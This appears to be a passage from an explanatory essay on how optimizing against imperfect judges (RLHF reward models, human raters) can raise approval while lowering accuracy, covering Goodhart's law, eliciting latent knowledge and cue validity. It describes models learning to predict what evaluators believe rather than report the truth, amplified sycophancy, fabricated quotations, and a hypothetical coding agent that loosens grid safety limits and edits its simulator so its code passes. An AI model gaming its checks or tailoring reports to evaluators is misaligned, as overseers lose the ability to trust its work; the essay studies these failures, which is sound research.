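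When errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, true value rises without limit as developers relax the penalty, provided it has no upper bound. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applied. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 short texts generated by a chat model. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found only modest scores, and the sequences were highly improbable. Using the best of them in 1 percent of answers would have increased KL divergence by about 13 units and reward by less than 0.03 points.

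These tails look light, which should make a fall in true quality less likely, but other experiments have found that it does fall when training optimizes hard against a reward model. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the assumption of independence is wrong.

### When errors depend on quality

There is good reason to doubt that a judge's errors are independent of an answer's quality, because a worthless answer doesn't have to fit the facts and can contain whatever impresses the judge. Even unbiased errors with light tails can defeat selection if they are concentrated among answers of a certain quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the judge scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes normally distributed errors on middling ones. The highest scores then go mostly to overrated middling answers, because large errors are more common than exceptional answers. Even very strict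 selection therefore doesn't get beyond the middling range.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a worse case, in which the judge's errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but have a heavier tail for worse answers. As selection tightens, the average quality of the selected answers falls without limit.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) allows the goal and the error to depend on each other, and defines the outcomes by what happens to the goal. Under benign Goodhart, the score loses its correlation with the goal among the selected answers, but the goal still rises to its maximum. Under weak Goodhart, the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and under strong Goodhart, it falls to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "weak" for a correlation near zero and "strong" for a negative one, so the two papers' labels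 don't match.

Majka and El-Mhamdi work out two cases. In one, goal and error are jointly normal. If m is the score an answer must beat, the average goal for large m is about

m · (Var(G) + Cov(G, ξ)) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ) + 2·Cov(G, ξ))

The average goal grows without limit whenever the goal varies more than the error, so Goodhart's law is benign. In the other case, the goal follows an exponential distribution, the errors follow a power law, and the worst answers receive the largest errors. In one version, an answer of quality g has probability e^(−g(x³ − 1)) of receiving an error above x, for any x above 1. An excellent answer then has almost no chance of a large error, while a nearly worthless one can receive an error of almost any size. As the measured score m rises, the average goal eventually shrinks like 1/m³, which is strong Goodhart.

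Judges in the two cases can look equally good. Suppose the goal has a mean and variance of 1, the error has a variance of 0.75, and their covariance is −0.3. The power-law example has exactly these values, and a normal distribution can have them too. In both cases, the judge's achievement is 0.65, which is better than the human average. The table shows the average goal among the highest-scoring answers.

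| Answers kept | Normal errors | Power-law errors, largest for the worst answers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Top 1 in 36 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Top 1 in 890 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Top 1 in 3,400 | 3.4 | 0.04 |
| Top 1 in 8,000 | 3.5 | 0.001 |

With normal errors, the correlation between score and goal drops to about 0.2 in the last row, but performance on the goal keeps improving. With power-law errors, selection works better at first and then destroys almost all of the quality. Someone who tested both judges by keeping the best of a few dozen answers would prefer the one with power-law errors.

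### A model that predicts what people will believe

The tail results treat errors as random values that selection happens to pick up. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, raises the possibility that a model might instead learn a rule that reproduces the judge's errors.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people approve the sequences whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the system must represent the tampering in some form. The developers therefore add a component called the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple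 cases where people can be confident of the answer.

At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A "direct translator" puts what the system has worked out into human terms. A "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the footage. The two give the same answers in every training case, so the training data cannot favor either. They differ only when the footage would fool a person, which is when the developers most need the truth. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces their mistakes.

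Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether training would produce the human simulator or an honest reporter. They find it plausible at first sight that honest reporting would be the natural result, since the system has already worked out what is happening. But they want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they can find one coherent way for it to fail. For example, one proposal has a person operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then supply the correct labels. A reporter could still pass by simulating a more thorough observer who checks every trick a human might think of, but it would fail when the system used a trick humans can't understand. Another proposal rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could get around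 this by using the internal state as a random seed to choose among stories that fit the footage.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized the argument as theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that the model can learn, every "robustly capable" model will output what the evaluator would believe. Raters' shared habit of giving too much credit for detail would be a mistake of this kind. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce such a model. In one of their examples, a model is trained on an engineer's labels for correct and incorrect code. Even if every label is right, the model may have learned to predict the engineer's verdict rather than whether the code is correct, and the difference will appear only with bugs too subtle for the engineer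 to find.

The assumptions are strong. A robustly capable model behaves optimally under every possible change in its environment, which no real model does. The second theorem also requires a training method that doesn't favor any one of the models that do equally well in training. Real training favors some solutions over others, and simulating a person may be easier or harder than reporting what the model already represents. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reviews evidence that models often have the relevant knowledge. They can estimate whether their own answers are right, and researchers have found patterns in their internal activity that track the truth. This makes honest reporting possible, but training on approval may or may not produce it.

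### Helpful up to a point

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, treat capability as the deciding factor. In their model, an agent pursues an imperfect proxy for what its designer wants. They compare the results with those of an agent that knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes. A robot controlled by an untrained network, for example, will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe.

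Their first result concerns an agent that knows its environment and finds the best policy for its proxy. To keep such an agent above a chosen safety threshold, the proxy must contain at least

(1 / p) · D

bits of information about the designer's true preferences. Here p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could expect to bring about any one particular outcome. D measures the gap between the safety threshold and the value an agent produces by pursuing an arbitrary goal. If D is 2 bits and p is one in a billion, the designer must supply 2 billion bits. With too little information, the agent's performance falls below the threshold, which Marklund and colleagues define as catastrophic. They illustrate the danger with a coding agent that runs a power grid and earns reward for few outages and good results in simulations. It loosens the safety limits that trigger shutdowns, then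 edits the simulator so that its code still passes.

The second result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns a restrained agent that maximizes

λ · (proxy reward) − KL(policy, uninformed policy)

This has the same form as the RLHF objective, with λ in place of 1/β and an uninformed policy in place of the starting model. No matter how little information the designer can supply, some proxy and some λ above zero let the agent do better than an uninformed one. Together, the two results describe a proxy that helps under limited optimization but leads to disaster when a sufficiently capable agent pursues it without restraint.

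How far this applies to a chatbot's answers depends on the assumptions:

- The objective is fixed and scores only outcomes. Developers who keep collecting new verdicts during training are doing something else, and Marklund and colleagues list this as a possible remedy.
- The basic bound treats the values of different outcomes as independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about another. A reward model relies on the opposite. Marklund and colleagues extend the bound to groups of outcomes with the same value and argue that it would still be very large, but their argument assumes that similar outcomes are attainable or unattainable together.
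- Goldilocks' Law guarantees only that a helpful proxy and a safe level of pressure exist. It does not show that a particular reward model is helpful, or where its benefits end.

### What follows for any imperfect judge

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue from the mathematics that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default under heavy optimization. They reason that no objective captures exactly what developers want and no training process satisfies its objective exactly, so some discrepancy always remains, and nobody can show that it is of a harmless kind. They add that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and they call for a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI.

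The two judges in the table support the claim about the breaking point, because their achievement is identical and their results under mild selection don't show what happens under stronger selection. The claim about the default is weaker, because not knowing how errors are distributed is no evidence that they are distributed badly. If goal and error are jointly normal, any judge whose scores correlate positively with the goal, however weakly, can guide selection indefinitely. The goal falls only under some further condition, such as heavy-tailed errors or errors that favor bad answers.

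Even the weaker claim that winning answers are worse than their scores suggest does not always hold. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula for the normal case, the average goal rises faster than the score if the covariance is below −Var(ξ). Such a judge underrates excellent answers and overrates bad ones, so the highest-scoring answers are better than their scores suggest.

An imperfect judge ranks some answers in the wrong order, so its top-scoring answer may not be the best one, but imperfection alone doesn't guarantee that it will reward appearance. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines how much damage such mistakes can do when the number of possible states is finite. In the paper, a proxy is catastrophic if maximizing it always leads to the worst state in the end. When no state is perfect, misjudging a single state can make a proxy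 catastrophic, because the mistake may give the worst state the top score. When some states are perfect, a catastrophic proxy must underrate all of them and also give a top score to one of the worst. If 100 out of 1,000 possible answers are perfect, that takes at least 101 mistakes.

A judge who gives full marks to even one perfect answer therefore cannot be catastrophic in this sense. This is somewhat reassuring for rating answers, since a correct answer usually has many acceptable wordings and raters will recognize at least a few. But it doesn't help when a wrong answer also gets full marks.

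## The view that the outcome depends on the cues

A third view is that the effect of training on accuracy depends on how the cues that win approval relate to correctness among the answers the model currently gives. Neither the judge's overall skill nor the strength of optimization settles the outcome. This view is suggested by the fact that a wrong answer that gets full marks does little damage while the model rarely gives it, but can do a great deal once training has made it common. The relationship between cues and correctness may be strong at the start of training and vanish later, or hold in one subject and reverse in another. The view therefore gives no general prediction about approval training, but it leads to an exact condition for when accuracy rises.

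### The covariance condition

The derivation below is original here, though each step is standard. It concerns a single prompt. Let π0(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, R(y) the reward for that answer, and T(y) its truth, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The RLHF objective, which sets average reward against KL divergence, has a known solution, stated by both Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, and Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*:

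π_λ(y) = π0(y) · e^(λR(y)) / Z(λ)

Here λ is the optimization pressure, the inverse of the KL price β, and Z(λ) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At λ = 0 the policy is the starting model. As λ grows, the logarithm of each answer's probability changes at a rate equal to its reward minus the current average reward:

d log π_λ(y) / dλ = R(y) − average R

Answers that score above average become more common and the rest become rarer. To see what this does to accuracy, multiply each answer's truth by the change in its probability and add up the results:

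d(average T) / dλ = average of T · (R − average R) = Cov(T, R)

The averages and the covariance are taken over the current policy's answers. Replacing T with R in the same calculation gives the variance of R, which is never negative, so average reward, unlike average truth, cannot fall as λ grows.

If a share p of the policy's answers are right, the covariance takes a simpler form:

Cov(T, R) = p(1 − p) · (average reward of right answers − average reward of wrong answers)

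Accuracy therefore rises as long as the policy's right answers get more reward on average than its wrong ones. It stops rising when the averages are equal, and falls if the wrong answers get more. As λ increases, the log-odds of a right answer change at a rate equal to the difference in average reward. If 60 percent of answers are right and the difference stays at one point, raising λ from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 and brings accuracy to 80 percent.

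Dividing the covariance by the variance of R gives the accuracy gained per point of reward. This is the slope of a regression of truth on reward, and it has the same sign as achievement, the lens model's correlation between verdict and truth. Achievement here is measured on the policy's current answers, so a test of the judge on the starting model's answers predicts only the first stretch of training.

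If the starting model never gives the right answer, p(1 − p) is zero and stays zero under any reward, because the solution only reweights answers the model could already give.

Developers can't infer the covariance from a reward model's overall correlation with correctness. Suppose half the prompts are easy, and the policy answers 90 percent of the easy ones correctly but only 10 percent of the hard ones. A reward model that gives every answer 5 points on easy prompts and 1 point on hard ones has a correlation of 0.8 with correctness. Optimizing against it achieves nothing, because the policy can't choose its prompts and every answer to a given prompt gets the same reward.

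### A test on flattering answers

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a closely related result about models that agree with a user's mistaken belief. They express the total change in agreement as a covariance between agreement and e^(λR) under the starting model. Under weak optimization, the direction of the change again depends on whether answers that agree with the user receive higher average reward than answers that correct the user.

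They then measured the difference on factual questions from collections such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, with added pressure from a user who either suggested a wrong answer or doubted the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average.

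The sign of this difference predicted what optimization did. Shapira and colleagues had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. On prompts where agreement earned more reward, choosing from more answers made the selected answer more likely to agree with the user's mistake, and on prompts where correction earned more, it made agreement less likely. They had measured the differences on another model's answers, so the sign carried over between models. A single accuracy figure for all the prompts would have averaged the two groups together.

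Whether optimization first raises or lowers accuracy depends on how strongly raters prefer some answers to others, not only on which answers they usually prefer. Suppose a question has one right answer and ten equally likely wrong ones. Raters prefer nine of the wrong answers to the right one 60 percent of the time, but they prefer the right answer to the tenth 99 percent of the time. Wrong answers win 54 percent of these comparisons. Yet a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to these preferences gives wrong answers a slightly lower average score than the right one, because the tenth answer's score is so low. Optimization raises accuracy very briefly by making the tenth answer rarer, then lowers it because the other nine all score higher than the right answer.

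### When the gain never stops

There is one case in which the covariance stays constant. Suppose truth is a matter of degree with no upper limit, and that reward and truth follow a joint normal distribution among the starting model's answers to a prompt. Multiplying a normal distribution by e^(λR) moves it along without changing its spread or its correlations. If the standard deviation of reward is 1, average reward rises by λ and the KL divergence is λ²/2. Suppose also that the reward model applies the judge's cue weights with perfect consistency, so that its correlation with truth is G·Re, the matching index times environmental predictability. In standard deviations,

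rise in approval = √(2·KL)

rise in truth = G·Re · √(2·KL)

If G·Re is 0.64, the average from Karelaia and Hogarth, a KL divergence of 2 raises approval by 2 standard deviations and truth by 1.28, and a KL divergence of 8 raises them by 4 and 2.56. Doubling the gains takes four times the KL divergence, but truth never falls. The 0.64 figure is only illustrative because it comes from comparing different cases, such as patients or job candidates, rather than several answers to one prompt.

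This result fails when errors are heavy-tailed, as the mathematics of Goodhart's law shows, or when accuracy has a ceiling. Suppose an answer counts as right if its quality exceeds the starting average, so that half the starting answers are right. Accuracy is then 90 percent at a KL divergence of 2 and 99.5 percent at 8. Approval keeps rising at the same rate, but accuracy can barely improve further. If the model lacks some of the facts, the ceiling is lower and accuracy reaches it sooner.

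The result also fails if the relationship between the cues and the truth changes. When reward is a weighted sum of cues, its covariance with truth is the sum of each cue's covariance with truth multiplied by that cue's weight. The judge sets the weights, but the covariances depend on the subject and on the model's answers. In an invented example, a judge gives equal weight to two uncorrelated cues, specific references and a confident tone. The table shows the gains at a KL divergence of 2 for three subjects in which these cues predict the truth differently.

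| Subject | True weight of references | True weight of confidence | G | Re | G·Re | Gain in approval | Gain in truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 2.0 | 1.56 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 2.0 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.20 | 0.36 | −0.07 | 2.0 | −0.14 |

Subject A might be one the model knows well, so that it gives references and sounds confident mostly when it is right. In subject B, tone is unrelated to correctness, yet half of the training effort goes into it. Subject C might consist of questions whose answers nobody knows, so confident answers tend to be wrong. The judge behaves identically in all three subjects, and approval rises by the same amount. Someone who validated the judge on subject A and then tracked only approval would have no warning that accuracy was falling in subject C.

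The cues in subject C still carry information about the truth. If a judge gave confidence a negative weight and references a positive one, in the right proportions, the judge's scores would have a correlation of 0.36 with the truth, and training would improve the answers. Training makes the answers worse only because this judge keeps the weights that worked elsewhere.

### Three answers to one prompt

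The relationship can also reverse within a single subject, just because training changes which answers are common. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, gives an example with three possible answers. Each answer has an acceptability (the probability that it is acceptable) and a spurious feature that raters reward even though it does not make an answer acceptable. The reward is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times the spurious feature.

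| Answer | Starting probability | Acceptability | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

On the starting model's answers this reward looks excellent. Its correlation with acceptability is 0.88, far above the human average of 0.55. Gans points out that under strong enough optimization the policy nevertheless gives almost nothing but answer 3, the worst of the three. The covariance condition shows where the decline starts. (Gans uses λ for the price of KL divergence, so the λ in the next table is the inverse of his.)

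| λ | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average reward | Average acceptability | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 10 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.20 |
| 28.6 | 92% | 2% | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 | 0.60 |
| 60 | 88% | 0% | 12% | 0.622 | 0.840 | 0.73 |
| 121 | 69% | 0% | 31% | 0.626 | 0.743 | 1.10 |
| 200 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |

The covariance turns negative at a λ of about 28.6, where acceptability peaks at 0.862. Beyond a λ of about 121, the answers are worse than they were before training. Average reward rises throughout, but between the peak and the last row it rises by only 0.015, while acceptability drops by almost a third of a point.

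The reward model did well at the start because answers 1 and 2 made up 98 percent of the answers, and it ranked those two correctly. Training then nearly eliminated answer 2, which left answers 1 and 3, and the reward model ranks those in the wrong order. In general, optimization first removes the bad answers that a judge can recognize, so the bad answers that remain are increasingly the ones the judge mistakes for good.

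The covariance between acceptability and reward has two parts here:

0.6 · Var(acceptability) + 0.4 · Cov(acceptability, spurious feature)

The first part is never negative, so, as Gans proves, optimizing a reward equal to acceptability cannot make the answers worse on average. The second part is negative from the start, because the answer with the most of the spurious feature is also the worst, but at first the variation in acceptability outweighs it. A spurious feature that is unrelated to quality throughout would waste some of the optimization but not reverse its effect.

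Picking the best of several answers with the same reward has the same problem, even without training. Acceptability peaks at 0.844 when the reward model picks from four answers. When it picks from 19 or more, answer 3 is among them so often that a single random answer would have been better.

Lamparth and colleagues similarly argue that a reward's measured dependence on a cue is a property of the reward and the set of answers together. In one experiment, they trained a small Llama model with a reward that subtracted points for length. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Confidence and accuracy both stayed about the same when they trained the model without the penalty, so the penalty caused the shift. They also prove that no score computed on a fixed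 set of test answers can distinguish a correction that worked from one that moved the problem to another cue, even if the testers know the true value of every answer. The difference appears only in the newly trained policy's answers.

### What keeps a cue informative

If training rewards a cue, the model will produce more of it. Whether the cue still indicates correctness then depends on how hard it is to add to a wrong answer. Economists have studied the same problem in people who want to make a good impression.

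Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) is the classic treatment. Employers in his model cannot see how productive applicants are, but can see their education. Suppose productive workers are worth 2 to an employer and others are worth 1, and that each unit of education takes a productive worker half a unit of effort and anyone else a full unit. Employers pay 2 to applicants with at least a certain amount of education and 1 to the rest. If the requirement is between 1 and 2 units, only productive workers find it worth meeting. Education then identifies them perfectly, even though in this example it teaches them nothing useful. If education took everyone the same effort, both groups would make the same choice, and employers would learn nothing from it.

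RLHF imposes a penalty of this kind through its KL term. Ensuring that an answer has a certain cue adds −log(a) to the KL divergence, where a is the probability that the starting model would have included the cue anyway. Suppose half the starting answers are right, and that half of the right answers but only a tenth of the wrong ones quote a source. If the reward depends only on the quotation, adding one increases the divergence by 0.7 for a right answer and 2.3 for a wrong one. As λ increases, the ideal policy comes to quote a source every time, and 83 percent of its answers are right, the same share as among the starting answers that quoted a source. The cue then no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, but training has made the model more accurate. If right and wrong answers had been equally likely to contain quotations, accuracy would have stayed at 50 percent.

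Actual training adjusts a network that the model uses for every prompt, rather than reweighting answers one at a time, so a model that learns to quote sources where it has them may also learn to make up quotations where it doesn't. Fabrication then becomes easy, and in the worst case the model attaches quotations to all its answers while accuracy stays at 50 percent. The formula alone cannot predict which of these outcomes a particular training run will approach. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, and such measurements could help answer that question.

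When raters check quotations, supporting an answer with one becomes harder only if the answer is wrong. Raters can't check a confident tone, though, and writing "certainly" is as easy in a wrong answer as in a right one. Spence's employers also learn from experience how productive their recruits are, and adjust their offers until pay matches productivity. A fixed reward model doesn't adjust, so it keeps rewarding a cue that no longer indicates a correct answer.

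Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik's *Muddled Information* (2019) extends the analysis to senders who differ in two ways: in what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in how good they are at gaming the measure. As the stakes rise, behavior reveals more about the second and less about the first. Frankel and Kartik apply this to credit scores, school tests and web search. In a simplified version, each sender's score is

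n + s·k

where n is the sender's natural level, k is gaming skill and s is the stakes. Suppose n and k are independent and vary equally. With no stakes, the score correlates perfectly with the natural level. The correlation falls to 0.71 when s is 1 and to 0.32 when s is 3.

The damage comes from differences in gaming skill. If everyone gamed equally well, all the scores would rise by the same amount and the order would stay the same, though a judge with a fixed pass mark would accept more bad work. A language model is probably better at producing convincing but unsupported text in some subjects than in others. It may imitate the style of medical research better than the style of a small field, because it has read much more medical research. As optimization gets stronger, the polish of an answer would then depend more on how well the model imitates the style and less on how well it knows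 the facts.

### Wrong cues or weak ones

Studies of human lying offer evidence about cues from people who want to be believed. A synthesis of 206 studies found that people correctly classify 54 percent of statements as true or deceptive, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, later used the lens model to test two explanations for this poor performance. People might rely on the wrong cues, or liars might give away so little that even the right cues would help little.

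Hartwig and Bond first worked out which cues people use from their verdicts rather than from what they say. The cues people use differ considerably from the ones they report. In a survey of 58 countries, people in 51 of them named averted eyes as a sign of lying more often than anything else. Yet eye contact had a correlation of only −0.15 with verdicts of deception, weaker than most of the 66 cues Hartwig and Bond examined. People were much more likely to think someone was lying if that person seemed incompetent or ambivalent, or told an implausible story. Asking raters why they preferred an answer may be similarly unreliable.

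For 57 of the cues, Hartwig and Bond could compare the correlation with people's verdicts to the correlation with actual lying. The two sets of figures had a correlation of 0.59. In 25 samples where researchers had measured both in the same study, the average correlation was 0.72. People therefore tend to rely on roughly the right cues, but they greatly overestimate how strong those cues are. The average cue had a correlation of 0.25 with people's verdicts, ignoring the sign, and only 0.09 with actual deception.

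Combining several cues, Hartwig and Bond broke down achievement as follows:

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

Environmental predictability is 0.36, the judges' consistency is 0.63 and the matching index is 0.93. Teaching these judges the ideal weights would raise their achievement only from 0.21 to 0.23. A model that applied their own weights with perfect consistency would reach 0.33, and no weighted sum of these cues could do better than 0.36. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average predictability of about 0.8 in other judgment tasks, so lie detection is unusual mainly in how weak its cues are.

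The matching index of 0.93 is the least secure of these numbers. Hartwig and Bond calculated it by dividing 0.21 by the other two factors, which came from different sets of studies. They also assumed that the part of people's verdicts not explained by the cues is unrelated to the truth. When they allowed for the small relation usually found in other lens model research, the index fell to between 0.73 and 0.86. It is about 0.75 if the average predictability and consistency are replaced with the medians they report, 0.46 and 0.61. These lower values are close to the average of 0.81 for judgment in general, so people may not be exceptionally good at choosing cues to deception. Even so, limited predictability reduces accuracy more than poor choice of cues does.

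Weak cues and wrong ones can produce the same achievement figure, but the distinction matters for training. A reward model with a matching index of 0.93 and predictability of 0.36 has a correlation of 0.33 with the truth, and so does one with a matching index of 0.42 and predictability of 0.79. In the normal case, the two would produce the same gains. Better instructions to the raters could more than double the second correlation but would hardly improve the first. Where cues are weak, Hartwig and Bond recommend increasing the behavioral differences between liars and truth tellers. This agrees with Spence's analysis, by which the judge should ask for something that is harder to supply when the claim is false.

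Detail used to partly meet that requirement. Liars in these studies gave fewer details than truth-tellers, with a correlation of −0.20 between lying and the amount of detail. Judges were right to treat a lack of detail as suspicious, though they gave it nearly twice that weight (−0.37). A person who invents a story has to make up each detail and keep it consistent with the rest, but a language model can produce an invented statistic as quickly as a real one, as it did in the open-access answer.

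## Do judges and reward models rely on valid cues?

Now that a model can easily invent details, a judge who trusts detail as much as before gives it too much weight. If a judge has only detail to judge by, however, changing the weights would not help much. To tell these two problems apart, researchers need to measure, on the same answers, how strongly each cue affects the verdict and how well it predicts the truth. Some of the best data on how people rate answers include only the effect on the verdict.

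### What people reward

Participants in the PRISM dataset, which dates from late 2023, first said how important various attributes of an AI's answers were to them, such as being factual, helpful or safe. They then held several conversations, each starting with up to four language models answering the same prompt, and rated every answer from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalyzes the ratings that 1,396 participants gave to 29,347 answers from 21 models.

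They estimated cue utilization by regression, comparing only answers to the same prompt and controlling for which model wrote an answer and where it appeared on the screen. Seven of their twelve features were rough measures of attributes in the survey. For example, the density of numbers and names stood in for being factual and informative. The survey did not ask about the other five. The table gives the change in rating associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in some of these features.

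| Feature | Measure of a surveyed attribute? | Change in rating (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Yes | +3.69 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | No | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Yes | +1.58 |
| Caution and caveats | Yes | +0.05 |

The five features missing from the survey explained at least as much of the ratings as the seven that represented what people said they valued. Length still mattered, though less (1.84 points), when participants compared two answers from the same model. The full regression explained only about a quarter of the variation within conversations. The rest could come from inconsistency, differences between people, or qualities that these simple measures miss, including correctness.

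Participants also described the answer they had chosen and gave reasons for the choice. They tended to see longer answers as more factual and informative, but the density of numbers and names made almost no difference. Their reasons closely followed these impressions and were only weakly related to length. Someone may sincerely report choosing an answer because it was factual, but have formed that impression partly from its length. Asking raters for their reasons is therefore a poor way to find out which cues they use, as Hartwig and Bond found with lie detection. Concrete requests were more informative, since participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones.

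PRISM contains no measure of correctness, so its data can show how people use length but not whether length is a valid cue. The median answer had 57 words, and at that size a longer answer may well contain more of what the person needed. Whether participants were right to give it 5.56 extra points depends on whether longer answers were more often correct.

### What reward models add

A reward model that behaved exactly like the bootstrapped judges of the lens model literature would inherit its raters' weights, but a reward model can also end up with weights that its raters never had. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for differences between reward models' and raters' weights using pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature. For instance, a language model rewrites an answer to add jargon, then rewrites the result to remove the jargon. Because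 both versions being compared are rewrites, the side effects of rewriting should largely cancel out.

Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs and compared the majority verdicts with the scores of four reward models, all trained on the same open preference dataset. On average, the models' preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

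Disagreement varied widely by feature. The reward models disagreed with people more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, but only about 15 percent of the time on structure, because people liked lists too. Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with being the answer people preferred and +0.36 with being the one the reward model preferred, so people mildly disliked these features in isolation while the reward models favored them. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three commercial language models as judges, which preferred the sycophantic answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people.

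Two details of the method make the exact figures less certain. Participants could declare a tie, but the formula for disagreement counts any pair without a majority for the altered answer as a preference for the other answer, so some of the disagreement may come from pairs that people found equally good. The rewrites also sometimes change more than the intended feature. In one example, the wordier version of a sentence about exercise also mentions cortisol and a recommendation of 30 minutes a day.

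The training data showed much weaker versions of the same preferences. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, people chose the structured answer 65.5 percent of the time when only one of the two was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4 percent of the time when only one contained it. The second figure doesn't necessarily mean that people liked jargon, since knowledgeable answers may contain more of it.

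An invented example shows how a reward model can turn such an association into a preference. Suppose raters care only about substance, and that jargon has a correlation of 0.3 with substance in the training answers. The reward model detects jargon perfectly, but it measures substance with an error that varies as much as substance itself. If substance and jargon are in standard units, the best linear prediction of the raters' verdicts is

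0.16 · jargon + 0.48 · measured substance

Including jargon in the model raises its correlation with the verdicts only from 0.71 to 0.72. But if two answers have the same substance, the reward model will on average score the one with more jargon higher, although the raters would have no preference. More comparisons of the same kind would not remove the jargon term, because it improves predictions on the training answers. Bootstrapping preserves a judge's weights when the model can measure every cue the judge uses. Otherwise, the model also gives weight to whatever tends to accompany the cues it measures badly.

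Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to break these associations by adding training examples. They took comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon or vague claims, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original preference. Further training on these examples reduced the reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. It also reduced the average gap between how often the models and people preferred the altered answer, from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

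Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. On length it fell by only 3.4 points. Disagreement on structure and sycophancy rose by about 4 or 5 points, because the reward models had not been giving those features too much weight, and training on the new examples made them give too little. To correct a weight, developers therefore need to know what it should be, which they can't learn from examples in which the feature always loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy on the corrected scores, so their results don't show what a model would do if length, for example, raised its reward less.

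They used human preference as the standard throughout, not truth. A reward model that disagrees with people could in principle be right, although it is hard to see why adding jargon to an answer would make it more accurate.

### Confidence

An assertive tone is among the easiest cues to supply, and raters respond to it strongly. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously and hid these instructions from the raters. One group of crowdworkers rated quality, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive each answer sounded. Assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68. This could mean that better answers sound more assertive, so the researchers checked 300 of the answers for errors themselves.

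The crowdworkers missed factual errors that the researchers caught, especially in assertive answers. They found more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The crowdworkers also overlooked a valid cue. The researchers found fewer factual errors in answers that used complex language, but the crowdworkers' count hardly varied with complexity.

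Crowdworkers had trouble separating facts from general impressions. When Hosking and colleagues showed them an answer that belonged to a different prompt, the crowdworkers rated it less factual, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers acknowledge that their own annotations are not a neutral standard either. They also noticed that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality. This is weak evidence about RLHF because Llama 2 differs from those models in many other ways.

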